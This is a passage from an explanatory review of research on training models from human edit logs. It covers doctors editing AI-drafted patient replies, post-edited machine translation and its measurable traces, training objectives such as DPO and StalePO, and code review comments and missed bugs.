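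A draft may also go unedited because nobody used it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, whose software drafted a reply to every patient message. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and 80% of the messages received no reply. A developer who gave unused drafts an edit distance of 0 would train mostly on text that no patient saw.

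### How a draft changes the doctor's answer

A draft can change what doctors write even when they read it carefully. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, with six cancer doctors and 100 invented patient questions. Each doctor first answered 26 questions in their own words, then edited replies drafted by GPT-4 until the replies were fit to send.

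The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, about a fifth the length of GPT-4's drafts, which averaged 169. After the doctors edited them, the drafts still averaged 160 words. The edited replies covered much the same topics as the drafts and differed clearly from what the doctors had written unaided. A small edit distance may therefore not mean that a draft was close to what the doctor wanted.

Editing the same drafts also made the doctors agree more with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the medical content of the replies they wrote themselves scored 0.10, and the medical content of the edited replies scored 0.52. Much of this agreement probably came from the shared draft, which matters because developers often take agreement between experts as a sign that a label is reliable. Some of the change may have been an improvement, since GPT-4 included advice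 that busy doctors tend to leave out.

Real use shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that in a hospital outside the English-speaking world, physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. But these physicians could start from a blank reply whenever they disliked the draft, so they may have kept only drafts that already matched what they wanted to say.

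The edited and unedited parts of a single reply can both be misleading evidence. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* gives an example of a physician who kept the draft's first paragraph word for word and added details about the patient to the second. The added details may be true but impossible for a model to know. The physician may have kept the first paragraph because it was what they would have written, or only because it was good enough.

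In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the doctors thought that sending GPT-4's draft unedited would risk severe harm in 7.1% of their assessments, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. The drafts were also less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, and more likely to give self-care advice. The edited replies largely kept this balance, so a model trained on them could learn to send fewer patients to a doctor than doctors writing without drafts would.

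## Machine translation, where edits keep traces of the draft and the editor

The doctors' edited replies stayed close to GPT-4's drafts, and edited translations also keep traces of the machine's version. Researchers can measure these traces by comparing edited translations with translations of the same text that people made without a draft. The edits also depend on who makes them, what the software shows and what the instructions allow, so a model trained on the log may learn the effects of any of these along with better translation.

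### How edited translations differ from unaided ones

Translated text tends to be simpler and more standardized than text that somebody wrote in the language from the start, and it keeps some of the grammar of the original. Linguists call this translationese. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, asked whether post-editing makes it stronger, and compared post-edited and unaided translations of the same news stories and subtitles with four measures:

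- Lexical variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has 4 different words out of 5, or 0.8.
- Lexical density is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all the words.
- The length gap is the difference in length between a translation and its source, divided by the length of the source.
- The grammar measure looks only at the order of the parts of speech, such as noun, verb, adverb.

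For the grammar measure, Toral built one statistical model of typical word-class orders in the source language and another for the target language, then calculated

$$\text{grammar score} = PP_{\text{source}}(T) - PP_{\text{target}}(T)$$

where PP, the perplexity, is higher the worse a model predicts the translation T. A low score means that the translation follows the source language's habits. The table gives the range across six comparisons, which cover four pairs of languages.

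| Measure | Post-edited, compared with unaided | Raw machine output, compared with unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical variety | 1.2 to 4.8% lower | 2.9 to 10.9% lower |
| Lexical density | 0.5 to 4.3% lower | 0.7 to 5.1% lower |
| Length gap | From 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1 to 38.5% lower |
| Grammar score | 2.0 to 13.8% lower | 3.1 to 33.7% lower |

The post-edited text always fell between the raw output and the unaided translation in variety, and it did so in grammar in five of the six comparisons. Editors seem to remove only some of the patterns in the machine output.

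The largest differences in length and grammar come from the least reliable dataset. Its unaided translators worked from Czech originals, while the machine translations were made from versions already translated into another language. In the subtitle data, professionals did the post-editing but volunteers did much of the unaided work. Toral suspects that volunteers translate more literally, which could explain why the length result reversed for French.

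Later findings are more consistent on vocabulary than on length. *Studying Post-Editese in a Professional Context* (Volkart and Bouillon, 2022) compared press releases that the European Investment Bank translated from English into French before and after it adopted machine translation. Vocabulary was 6% less varied in the post-edited texts, though their English originals were also 4% less varied. Post-editing moved length further from the source, with the French 37% longer than the English, compared with 31% for unaided translations. Older statistical systems tended to keep the source's length, while neural ones tend to produce lengths similar to those of the translations they trained on. The traces in a log may therefore depend on which system wrote the drafts.

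The traces may also be getting fainter. Farrell, in *Current evidence of post-editese*, had about 40 students translate one short Wikipedia extract into Italian and post-edit another. One extract contained "there are" four times. Students working unaided translated it with something other than the two most obvious Italian phrases 43% of the time, and post-editors only 11%. Counting one common phrase in each extract correctly classified 70 to 75% of the texts as edited or unaided. The same method had classified every text correctly in a 2018 test with six translators and an older system. Toral also cites an experiment by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a program using 55 features could tell edited news from unaided translations. A difference too small to notice in one text can still affect a model trained on thousands of texts that all differ in the same way.

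Post-edited translations can still be good. In *Beyond Human-Only*, Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024) had professional raters mark errors in English-to-German translations and scored them so that lower was better. The best machine system scored 3.30, and 2.98 after human post-editing. New translations by unaided professionals scored 3.79, although an older set of human translations scored 2.80. The post-edited versions remained very similar to the drafts. From Chinese into English, the edited machine output also scored better than the new unaided translations, at 1.87 against 2.05. In literary translation, where a lack of variety should matter most, *Extending CREAMT* (2025) found that professionals who edited a language model's drafts worked much faster than those translating unaided, with similar creativity.

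### Recognizing the editor

Góis and Martins (2019), in *Translator2Vec*, tested whether a program could recognize people from their edits. Unbabel, a translation company, recorded the keystrokes, mouse clicks and pauses of 332 people as they corrected machine-translated customer service emails. The researchers turned each session into a list of actions, such as waiting 23 seconds, jumping forward eight words and deleting one. They then trained programs to identify the editor, using data from a handful of people who had each edited hundreds of documents.

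| Information given to the program | German, 7 editors | French, 6 editors |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 14% | 17% |
| Final version | 27% | 30% |
| Draft and final version | 30% | 35% |
| List of actions | 84% | 67% |

An ordinary edit log contains only the draft and the edited text, which are weak evidence of who the editor was, though they allow identification with about twice the accuracy of chance. Most of the identifying information is in how people work. In another test, mouse actions alone identified the editor in 56% of the German sessions and 55% of the French ones. Leaving out every action that changed the text lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 percentage points. Recognizing an editor from the text alone would be much harder with hundreds of candidates instead of six or seven.

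What editors know about the subject leaves a clearer mark on the text. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, asked two groups to correct French machine translations of research abstracts about language technology. One group had 16 experts in the field, and the other had four translators, linguists or translation students. On 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the experts left 68 of the machine's 353 errors unchanged, or 19%. The translators left 131 of 358, or 37%. (The totals differ slightly because annotators marked each edited text separately.)

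The experts also reworded 99 passages that were already correct, twice as many as the translators, and introduced 33 new errors, compared with the translators' 26. Across the whole collection, the experts' edit rate was 14 to 24%, depending on the translation system, while the translators' was 7 to 11%. The translators missed more errors, perhaps because they didn't know the technical terms or because their training had taught them to change only what was necessary, so their lower edit rate doesn't mean they received better drafts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the researchers encouraged the experts to edit abstracts of their own papers, and an author may correct a sentence from memory of the research instead of from the English text.

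How much people edit can also depend on where they expect errors, or on the kinds of error they are used to seeing. In a study by Liu and colleagues, post-editors changed 68% of the German passages from the best machine system but only 35% of the human translations, although the machine translations were better. The researchers suggest that the editors overlooked mistakes in the human translations because the style was familiar.

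### Highlights and house style

The editing software can change the log even if the drafts and the quality standard stay the same. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether highlighting possible errors helps professional translators. Twelve people edited translations into Italian and twelve into Dutch, all from the same English social media posts and biomedical abstracts. In each language, three people saw no highlights and three used each of the highlighting methods in the table. The table gives the share of the text that they changed.

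| Highlights shown | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Places that at least two of three earlier editors had changed | 12% | 10% |
| Places where the translation model was uncertain | 13% | 11% |
| Places flagged by a program trained on human error markings | 16% | 9% |

Italian translators with highlights edited more than twice as much as those without, whichever method chose the highlights. The three methods often marked different words, overlapping by only 15 to 39%. Dutch translators with highlights edited about a third less than those without, although Sarti and colleagues also describe the two rates as roughly the same. No translators saw random highlights, so it is unclear whether those would have had the same effect.

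Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may explain the contrast between the languages. But each group had only three people, and the Italians without highlights may have been light editors. Most of the translators said that the highlights hadn't influenced them, but those who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of the 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted. If a company introduced highlights at the same time as a new model, however, it could conclude from its Italian log that the model had become much worse.

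Edits also depend on the editors' instructions. Some companies tell post-editors to fix only errors, while others also let them improve the style. In *Confident but Wrong*, Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied about 66,000 post-edits of translations from English into Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. The editors could make stylistic changes but didn't have to. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify 200 edits from each type of text. It labeled 49.5% of the literary edits purely stylistic, though elsewhere in the paper this figure covers all subjective edits, and style alone accounts for 41%. In news, most edits fixed punctuation and spelling.

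### Programs that learn to edit

In automatic post-editing, a program receives a source text and its machine translation and learns to produce the version a human editor would. The basic test is whether its output is better than the unedited translation. Researchers competed at this task in an annual contest, which moved to languages with weaker systems as machine translation into German improved. According to Wijesiri and colleagues, no entry in 2023 beat the unedited translations from English into Marathi.

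The systems that worked for German usually trained on millions of artificial edits. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, used no human edits. They translated text in the target language into English and back, then trained a program to recover the original from the result. The program learned to turn stiff machine output into natural text, and people judged its results better than the unedited translations. It could not learn any company's preferences, because its training data contained only ordinary text and machine-made copies of that text.

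A common failure is over-correction, where a program changes text that was already fine. Large language models can do this without training on edits. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), language models acting as editors changed 87 to 99% of human-written draft translations, while human editors changed 52%. The models also tended to leave overly literal passages alone and rewrite freer ones, but human editors were slightly more likely to revise the literal passages. GPT-5.5 likewise edited heavily when it played the doctor.

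Leaving the draft alone is hard to beat partly because researchers score outputs against the editor's version, which often keeps much of the draft's wording. If the machine's English translation is "Kindly furnish your name below" and the editor changes only "furnish" to "enter", copying the draft gives an edit rate of 1 in 5, or 20%. A program that writes "Type your name here" gets 3 in 5, or 60%, although many readers would prefer its sentence.

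Wijesiri and colleagues trained small models on several sets of post-edits, then added a penalty for using words that weren't in the draft. A large enough penalty forces the model to copy the draft. They raised the penalty in steps to see whether any amount of editing was better than none. The table gives edit rates against the human final versions for one model, Gemma 3 1B, where lower is better.

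| Texts | Unedited drafts | Trained program | Trained program with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala, literature | 25.0% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Sinhala, drafts from a weak system | 59.2% | 56.9% | 55.2% |
| Tamil, news | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.7% |
| Marathi | 22.9% | 22.2% | 21.7% |

On Sinhala literature, the program did best when the penalty made it copy the draft. Even without the penalty, it copied the draft in 71.5% of 200 passages, although all of them needed edits, and only 4% of its outputs matched the human version. When it changed a word, it gave nearly the same average probability to correct changes (0.81) as to unnecessary ones (0.80). A developer therefore couldn't separate the good edits from the unnecessary ones by accepting only those with high probabilities.

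The quality of the drafts doesn't fully explain these results, because the program improved the Marathi drafts, which were about as good as the literary Sinhala ones. The amount of stylistic editing doesn't fully explain them either, because a program trained on post-edits of Sinhala Wikipedia articles made useful edits, even though those post-edits had the same share of style changes as the literary ones. Removing the style and retranslation edits from the literary data didn't help.

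Wijesiri and colleagues think the problem is that editors fix the same kind of passage in conflicting ways, which leaves no rule to learn. The evidence is indirect, but it fits with the professional writers who all disliked the same phrase and each replaced it differently. If this explanation is right, filtering out a whole type of edit, as was done for clinical notes, won't work on every log. For new projects, Wijesiri and colleagues recommend that editors mark necessary corrections separately from optional improvements as they work.

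### Learning from the draft as well as the correction

Automatic post-editing still needs a draft to correct, and many companies would rather improve the translation model itself. Berger and colleagues argue that post-edits are well suited to this. Choosing between two translations can be hard when one is more fluent and the other more faithful. A post-editor changes a translation because it isn't good enough, so it should be clear that the edited version is preferred.

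Fine-tuning followed by preference optimization worked best in their experiments, and the models' probabilities suggest why. Ordinary fine-tuning made both the post-edits and the uncorrected drafts more likely, even though the drafts weren't in the training data, because the two texts share most of their words. The table shows how often each model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft, excluding drafts that editors left unchanged.

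| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 61.7% | 57.2% |
| Preference optimization | 68.3% | 62.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference optimization with a fine-tuning term | 69.3% | 68.4% |

The small fall for Russian after fine-tuning could be due to chance, because the test set was small. But fine-tuning clearly did little to teach the model which of the two versions was better. Even the best model assigned a higher probability to the uncorrected draft in about three pairs out of ten.

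Berger and colleagues used a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the draft and its post-edit. Ordinary DPO always rewards a wider gap. That makes sense when repeated comparisons sometimes go the other way, which limits the gap, but in the log the post-edit always wins, so nothing limits it.

The best Russian model scored 94.8 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 93.8 for the human post-edits. A model might exceed the editors by combining their corrections with what it had already learned. But Berger and colleagues used only automatic scores, and they used a smaller version of the same scoring program to decide when to stop training. Sarti and colleagues found that this family of programs can score post-edits inaccurately. On biomedical texts, the scores showed no improvement from editing, while human raters saw a large one.

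### When the edits are older than the model

Berger and colleagues' models began no better than the post-edits. A company that upgrades its translation system may face the opposite problem, because its log contains corrections to an older system that the new model already outperforms. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) call these corrections stale preferences in *StalePO*. They work on translation at Amazon, where people had post-edited an older system's output and the company wanted to improve a much larger model, GPT-OSS 120B.

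A post-edit can be worse than the new model's translation overall but better in one respect. Suppose an editor changed "furnish" to "enter" in an old draft, producing "Kindly enter your name below", and the new model writes "Type your name herein". The old correction is a poor sentence to copy, but the editor's change still shows that the company wants plainer words.

Across the researchers' 24,220 English-to-Hindi post-edits, the average edit rate was 0.426 against the old system's drafts and 0.517 against the new model's translations. The post-edit was closer to the old draft in 55% of cases and to the new translation in 24%, and the rest were ties. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would editors following instructions to correct only what was wrong. Either way, a model that imitates the post-edits also learns to write like the old system.

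DPO isn't a reliable solution, because it only widens the gap between the two texts. It can do so by making the post-edit more likely, which is the wrong direction if the new model already writes something better. Dhaipule and colleagues therefore designed an objective that tends to make both old texts less likely, and the draft most of all. With y for the old draft, y′ for its post-edit and b for a translation that the new model wrote before training, the loss is

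$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma\big(r(y')\big) - \sigma\big(r(y') - r(y)\big) + \lambda \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)}\right)$$

The score r compares a text's current probability with its probability before training:

$$r(y) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha\, D(x, y)\right)$$

The term σ(r(y′)) falls when the post-edit becomes less likely. The next term, which is subtracted, grows when the draft falls further behind the post-edit. Suppose training moves the post-edit's score from 0 to −1 and the draft's to −3. This part of the loss is then 0.27 − 0.88, or −0.61. If the scores move to 1 and −1 instead, the gap is still 2, but this part of the loss is higher, at 0.73 − 0.88, or −0.15. The DPO loss would be the same in both cases. The new loss is lower in the first case, where both texts become less likely, though this doesn't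 guarantee that every training step makes both less likely.

Lowering the probability of two texts doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and it could damage translations that were already good. The term with λ prevents this. It is zero as long as b, the model's own earlier translation, is at least as likely as before training, and it is λ × 0.69 if b's probability falls by half. The researchers call this term an anchor, which is unrelated to anchoring in editors.

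The last part, D, works word by word. At each position in the text, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved from the original ones, then adds up the results:

$$D(x, y) = \sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y_{<t} is the text before position t. Without D, the loss depends only on the probability of each whole text, so a large change at one word could cancel out a change at another. The model could also come to overuse a few words. Since training mostly lowers the scores r, including D in them discourages large changes at any position. The weight α was 0.25 in the main experiment.

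For Hindi, the researchers used another language model to select post-edits that made the wording more conversational or fixed punctuation. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 5,000 new translations on seven criteria, including style, fluency, accuracy and terminology. The table shows the change in the percentage of segments that passed, compared with the untrained model. The last column is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference, here the post-edit.

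| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 37.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 | 45.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 39.1 |
| New objective without D | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 | 41.0 |
| Full new objective | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 | 36.4 |

Imitating the post-edits raised BLEU by 8.4 points but barely changed the share of translations that passed every check. The full objective raised that share by 14.9 points and had the lowest BLEU of any method.

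Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments also found that accuracy fell, by 3.5 points. Most of the drop came from minor cases where the model left something untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. Amazon's style guide asks for everyday words, which in Hindi often means writing an English word such as "enter" in Hindi script instead of using a formal Hindi word. The trained model simplified some translations that didn't need it, probably because it learned which way the editors changed the text but not how far to go. Supervised fine-tuning slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because it kept the editors' sentences as a target.

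The professional translators otherwise confirmed the result, with a gain of 13.8 points in the share of segments that passed all seven checks. Amazon doesn't allow the researchers to publish the pass rates, so the gain could be from 20% to 34% or from 80% to 94%. The results also come from only one training run per method. For Turkish, where the log had no filter and the new model was already better, the gain was only 4.6 points, and no human translators checked it.

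Dhaipule and colleagues say that all three parts of the objective are necessary. Each part alone changed the overall pass rate by less than one point. But the version without D still gained 7.4 points, so two of the parts together produced about half of the full gain.

The method is useful only when the post-edits are better than the new model's translations in some ways and worse in others. If they are better in every way, the researchers recommend imitating them, as Berger and colleagues did, and if they are worse in every way, the model can't learn anything from them. A company therefore needs to compare its new model's translations with the old post-edits before it chooses a training method, and that comparison can also be wrong.

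### Post-edits as test answers

If Amazon had chosen a model by BLEU, it would have picked the one that imitated the post-edits, because the company's test answers were also post-edits of an old system. A model scores well on such a test by using the same words as the old drafts wherever the editors left them alone. In the earlier example, the old system's "Kindly furnish your name below" would beat "Type your name here" by 20% to 60%, even if every customer preferred the second.

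Other studies found similar results, even when the references weren't post-edits. Freitag and colleagues saw BLEU fall in many of their tests while human judges preferred the corrected text. Berger and colleagues found that word-matching scores dropped after preference optimization without any visible loss of quality, so they switched to automatic quality models.

A low BLEU score doesn't show that a model is good, since random words would also score badly. Dhaipule and colleagues needed the translators' judgments to show that their model's departures from the references were justified. Lower BLEU scores also didn't always go with more passed checks in their results. The version without D passed many more checks than DPO and had a higher BLEU score.

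One remedy is to have people post-edit each system's output separately and compare how much they change, as Snover and colleagues did. Each system then gets a reference close to its own wording. But that means paying for new edits with every upgrade, the expense Amazon was trying to avoid, and the results still depend on the editors. When editing output from the same three translation systems, the experts in Minder and colleagues' study changed about twice as much as the translators did.

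Automatic scores that don't use a reference take less human work, but they can miss most of an improvement. In Minder and colleagues' study, editing raised one such score by less than one point on a scale of about 100. When human annotators scored a subset of the abstracts for errors, the translators' edits raised scores by 16 points and the experts' edits by 26.

Old post-edits can still be useful in a test as evidence of particular mistakes. A developer could check whether the new model still writes "furnish" where editors wanted a plainer word, and accept "enter", "type" or any other good answer. That takes more work than counting matching words, because someone has to decide what each edit was meant to fix.

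## Code review, where edits show what reviewers look at

The purpose of an edit is easier to identify when somebody wrote down the reason, as code reviewers often do. At many software companies, programmers must submit a change for review before it becomes part of the program. Colleagues comment on particular lines, the programmer submits a revised version, and this repeats until the reviewers approve the change. GitHub calls a submitted change a pull request. According to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024), at least one other developer must review every change at Google, and each review moves through successive snapshots of the files.

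The record below uses a bug from an experiment in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), but the comment and the fix are invented. In the example, a shop wants to give members at levels 2 to 4 a 10% discount.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Submitted code | `if (level > 2 && level < 5) discount = 0.1;` |
| Comment | Members at level 2 should get this too. |
| Revised code | `if (level >= 2 && level < 5) discount = 0.1;` |

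In code review, the submitted code corresponds to the draft in other edit logs, although until recently a person usually wrote it. Unlike a doctor, who corrects a note directly, a reviewer normally comments on the code and leaves the correction to its author. The author may misunderstand the comment, reject it, or fix something else at the same time.

*Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) measured how often developers act on review comments in ConQAT, which monitors software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. Developers acted on more than 90% of comments in ConQAT but only 65% in GROMACS. Between 10% and 22% of the changes were made without a review comment. ConQAT's developers said nearly all of their uncommented changes were the author's own idea. Training a model on each comment paired with the next revision will therefore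 teach it some changes that nobody asked for.

### What reviewers comment on

Most of the problems that code review catches are not bugs, although bugs are what programmers mostly hope it will catch. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students. They counted anything that the reviewers agreed was below standard as a defect, which gave 388 at the company and 371 among the students. About 75% of the defects made the code harder to understand or change without affecting what the program visibly did. Examples include an uninformative name or a function in the wrong place. The programmers had all tested their code before the review, so they had probably fixed some of the bugs already.

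Beller and colleagues classified more than 1,400 changes that authors actually made and found nearly the same split, with between 69 and 81% of the changes concerning maintainability. Changes to code comments were the most common kind, at about 20%, and another 10% were renames.

Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, and 44% said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code. Only 14% of the 570 review comments they read were about defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as removing unused code. The 14% probably understates what reviewers found, because the sample included code authors' replies and left out comments that nobody answered. Still, most of the defects were simple logic errors, and only five comments were about security.

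The programmers thought finding defects took more understanding of the code than any other part of reviewing. Some admitted they looked only for obvious bugs in code they didn't know. Others complained about colleagues who commented on formatting but missed a security problem.

A model trained on a review log would therefore learn mostly about names, explanations and tidiness. These are worth learning. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues in which adding a feature took 28% longer in a poorly structured program than in a better structured one that did the same things. But the mix of comments depends on how easy problems are to see as well as how much they matter.

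The choice of editor may matter less in code review than in other kinds of editing. The professional writers who edited the same paragraphs made very different numbers of edits, but in the ConQAT project the choice of reviewer had no detectable effect on the number of changes. ConQAT's developers attribute this to their long collaboration, so reviewers who have not worked together may differ more.

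### Bugs in the last file

A review log leaves out whatever the reviewers missed, and what they miss depends partly on the order of the files. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that files near the end of the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of the change and whether the file contained tests. Those files might have had fewer problems, so this result alone doesn't show that reviewers neglected them.

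The researchers therefore asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of similar length. They didn't mention that the change contained two bugs, the discount error and one that doubled the shipping cost for customers in Britain. About half of the participants saw the discount error in the first file and the shipping error in the last, and the rest saw the reverse.

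| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping error | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The result for the discount error is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for the shipping error is too small to rule out chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. When the researchers asked afterward whether the position of the discount error had affected them, 73% said no, so a company couldn't rely on its reviewers to report the problem.

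Suppose 100 changes have an error like this in the first file, and 100 others have the same error in the last. At these rates, reviewers would catch 61 and 36 of them, and miss the other 103. A developer who treated uncommented code as approved would count more than half of these errors as good code. If the files are listed alphabetically, reviewers would also comment on errors in `Account.java` more often than on errors in `Warehouse.java`, so a model that sees file names could learn to flag fewer errors in files late in the alphabet.

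Reviewers pay less attention to each file in a larger change. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests and estimated that each extra file lowers the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%. Ten extra files would lower the odds by about 60%. They point out that a file without comments may be correct, or a reviewer may have checked it silently or overlooked it.

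Often nobody reviewed the code. Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code continuously, and only two did. In Fregnan and colleagues' data, only 12% of pull requests had a review comment from a person. A record of which files a reviewer had open, like the one in the experiment, would at least show which code nobody looked at.

### Models that carry out comments and models that write them

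Developers use code review logs to train some models to revise code in response to comments and others to write the comments. A model of the first kind receives the submitted code and a reviewer's comment, and learns to produce the revised code. This avoids much of the problem of ungrounded edits, because the comment can supply information that the reviewer had and the model lacked. If a reviewer writes that the discount now starts at level 2, the model's input includes the shop policy behind the edit.

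Reviewers can draw on knowledge of the project that isn't in the submitted code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) quotes one reviewer's comment, "Refer to sdk/hdinsight/ci.yml for batch release setup." A model that sees only the submitted code could learn from many such comments to send people to files that don't exist, much as a medical scribe program can learn to invent potassium levels.

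Li and colleagues introduced CodeReviewer, an early model of this kind, in 2022 and trained it on tasks such as judging the quality of a change and writing comments, according to *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026). *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments* (2024) points out that researchers at the time commonly trained on comments without selecting the good ones.

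Google and Meta use models daily to turn reviewers' comments into code edits. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning*, by Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, reports that reviewers at Google write millions of comments a year and that code authors spend about an hour of active work on each change after sending it for review. Google's tool suggests an edit that would resolve a comment. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* reports that the share of comments resolved this way doubled between the beta and the full internal launch.

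DX's *Reducing Code Review Time at Google* reports that the model made a suggestion for about half of the eligible comments, and that reviewers attached 63% of the suggestions to their comments. Code authors previewed 34% of the attached suggestions and applied 70% of those. Multiplying the four figures gives 7.5%, which matches the share of comments that DX says the tool resolved.

Authors therefore applied only about 24% of the suggestions that reviewers had attached. They never opened two thirds of the suggestions, and they liked most of the ones they did open. Someone who knew only which suggestions they applied might wrongly conclude that the other 76% were bad.

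Meta's system is the best documented. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) started with 5,000 review comments, each paired with the next patch from the code's author, and excluded changes that had failed a test or another automatic check. Two experts then checked whether each comment was clear and asked for a code change, and whether the patch made that change. Only 2,900 pairs (58%) passed, so the automatic checks were not enough to identify good training examples.

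Contractors spent 14 weeks labeling more pairs, which brought the total to 18,000. The researchers then trained a small model to imitate these labels, and it added 46,000 pairs in less than a day. In a test, people had also accepted about 88% of the pairs the model accepted. If that rate held, about 5,500 of the new pairs were bad. The researchers judged that a larger dataset could make up for a slight drop in quality.

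The researchers fine-tuned Llama, Meta's open model, on the small dataset and the large one, and compared both versions with GPT-4o. An exact match means that the model produced the same file as the human author.

| Model | Training pairs | Exact matches | Comments resolved in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 59.2% | 10.5% or 13% |
| Llama, small dataset | 2,900 | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama, large dataset | 64,000 | 68.0% | 19.7% |

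The last column covers comments that called for a code change and gives the share where the author applied the model's patch. Maddila and colleagues give two different figures for GPT-4o. The table probably overstates how much the larger dataset helped. The test had only 206 examples, so the two Llama models differ by 10 exact matches. The second model could also read much more text at once, and the company introduced the models in different months instead of comparing them side by side.

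The fine-tuned models learned Meta's coding habits. Meta writes much of its code in Hack, a language derived from PHP. In one example, GPT-4o produced working code with an outdated PHP function, while both Llama models wrote what Meta's engineers would have written. Review logs seem well suited to teaching a company's conventions, since reviewers comment on them so often.

Meta also ran a randomized trial to see whether the suggestions slowed down reviews. Reviewers spent 6.7% more time on each change because they were also checking the model's patches. Meta then collapsed the suggestions for reviewers and showed them in full only to authors, and the slowdown disappeared. Collapsing them may also mean that fewer people look closely at a patch before the log records it as accepted.

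### Choosing which comments to trust

Some researchers use language models to clean up the training data. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* describes a system that assesses comments for qualities such as clarity, conciseness and civility. But a clear, concise and civil comment can still be wrong about the code.

*Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposes using a reviewer's past work as an author and reviewer as a sign of how good their comments are. This makes sense for open-source projects, where commenters range from beginners to experts. At Microsoft, 82% of the programmers said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more detailed.

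Experience may not keep reviewers from missing errors in the last file, though. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, the file's position predicted whether people found the discount error, but their programming and reviewing experience did not. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience. In any case, cleaning and weighting can improve the use of existing comments but can't recover the ones reviewers should have written about code they never read.

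### Checking reviewers against tests and later bugs

Automatic tests, which run a program and compare its result with the correct one, could reveal some of these missing comments. A test would find the discount error, but only if someone had written one for a member at level 2. Tests don't measure whether a name is clear, so they don't help with most of what reviewers change. Programmers also tend to test their code before review. If the submitted code and the revision pass the same tests, the tests can't show that the reviewer's request improved anything.

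Bugs found later are a more independent check. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, cite evidence that parts of a program with a higher share of reviewed changes tend to need fewer fixes after release. Tracing a particular bug to a particular review is much harder. Rahman, Codabux and Roy counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in it. They identified the fixes by words such as "error" and "crash" in programmers' descriptions of their changes.

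By this measure, reviewers had missed a bug in 57% of the 756,814 files. That seems far too high, and the researchers don't claim the measure is exact. The fix may have concerned an older bug or another part of the file. The rate rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for those in thirtieth. This increase fits Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, but it is small.

The odds of receiving comments during the earlier review were about 17% higher for files with a supposed missed bug. Difficult code probably leads to both comments and bugs, since comments are unlikely to cause bugs. A developer who used later bug fixes to grade reviewers might therefore penalize those who reviewed the hardest files.

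Bug reports are also less complete than sales figures. The shop has sales figures for every product, but a bug is recorded only if someone runs into it and reports it, so heavily used code will look worse than code that hardly anyone runs. And if a reviewer has the author replace a piece of code, nobody learns whether the original would have failed.

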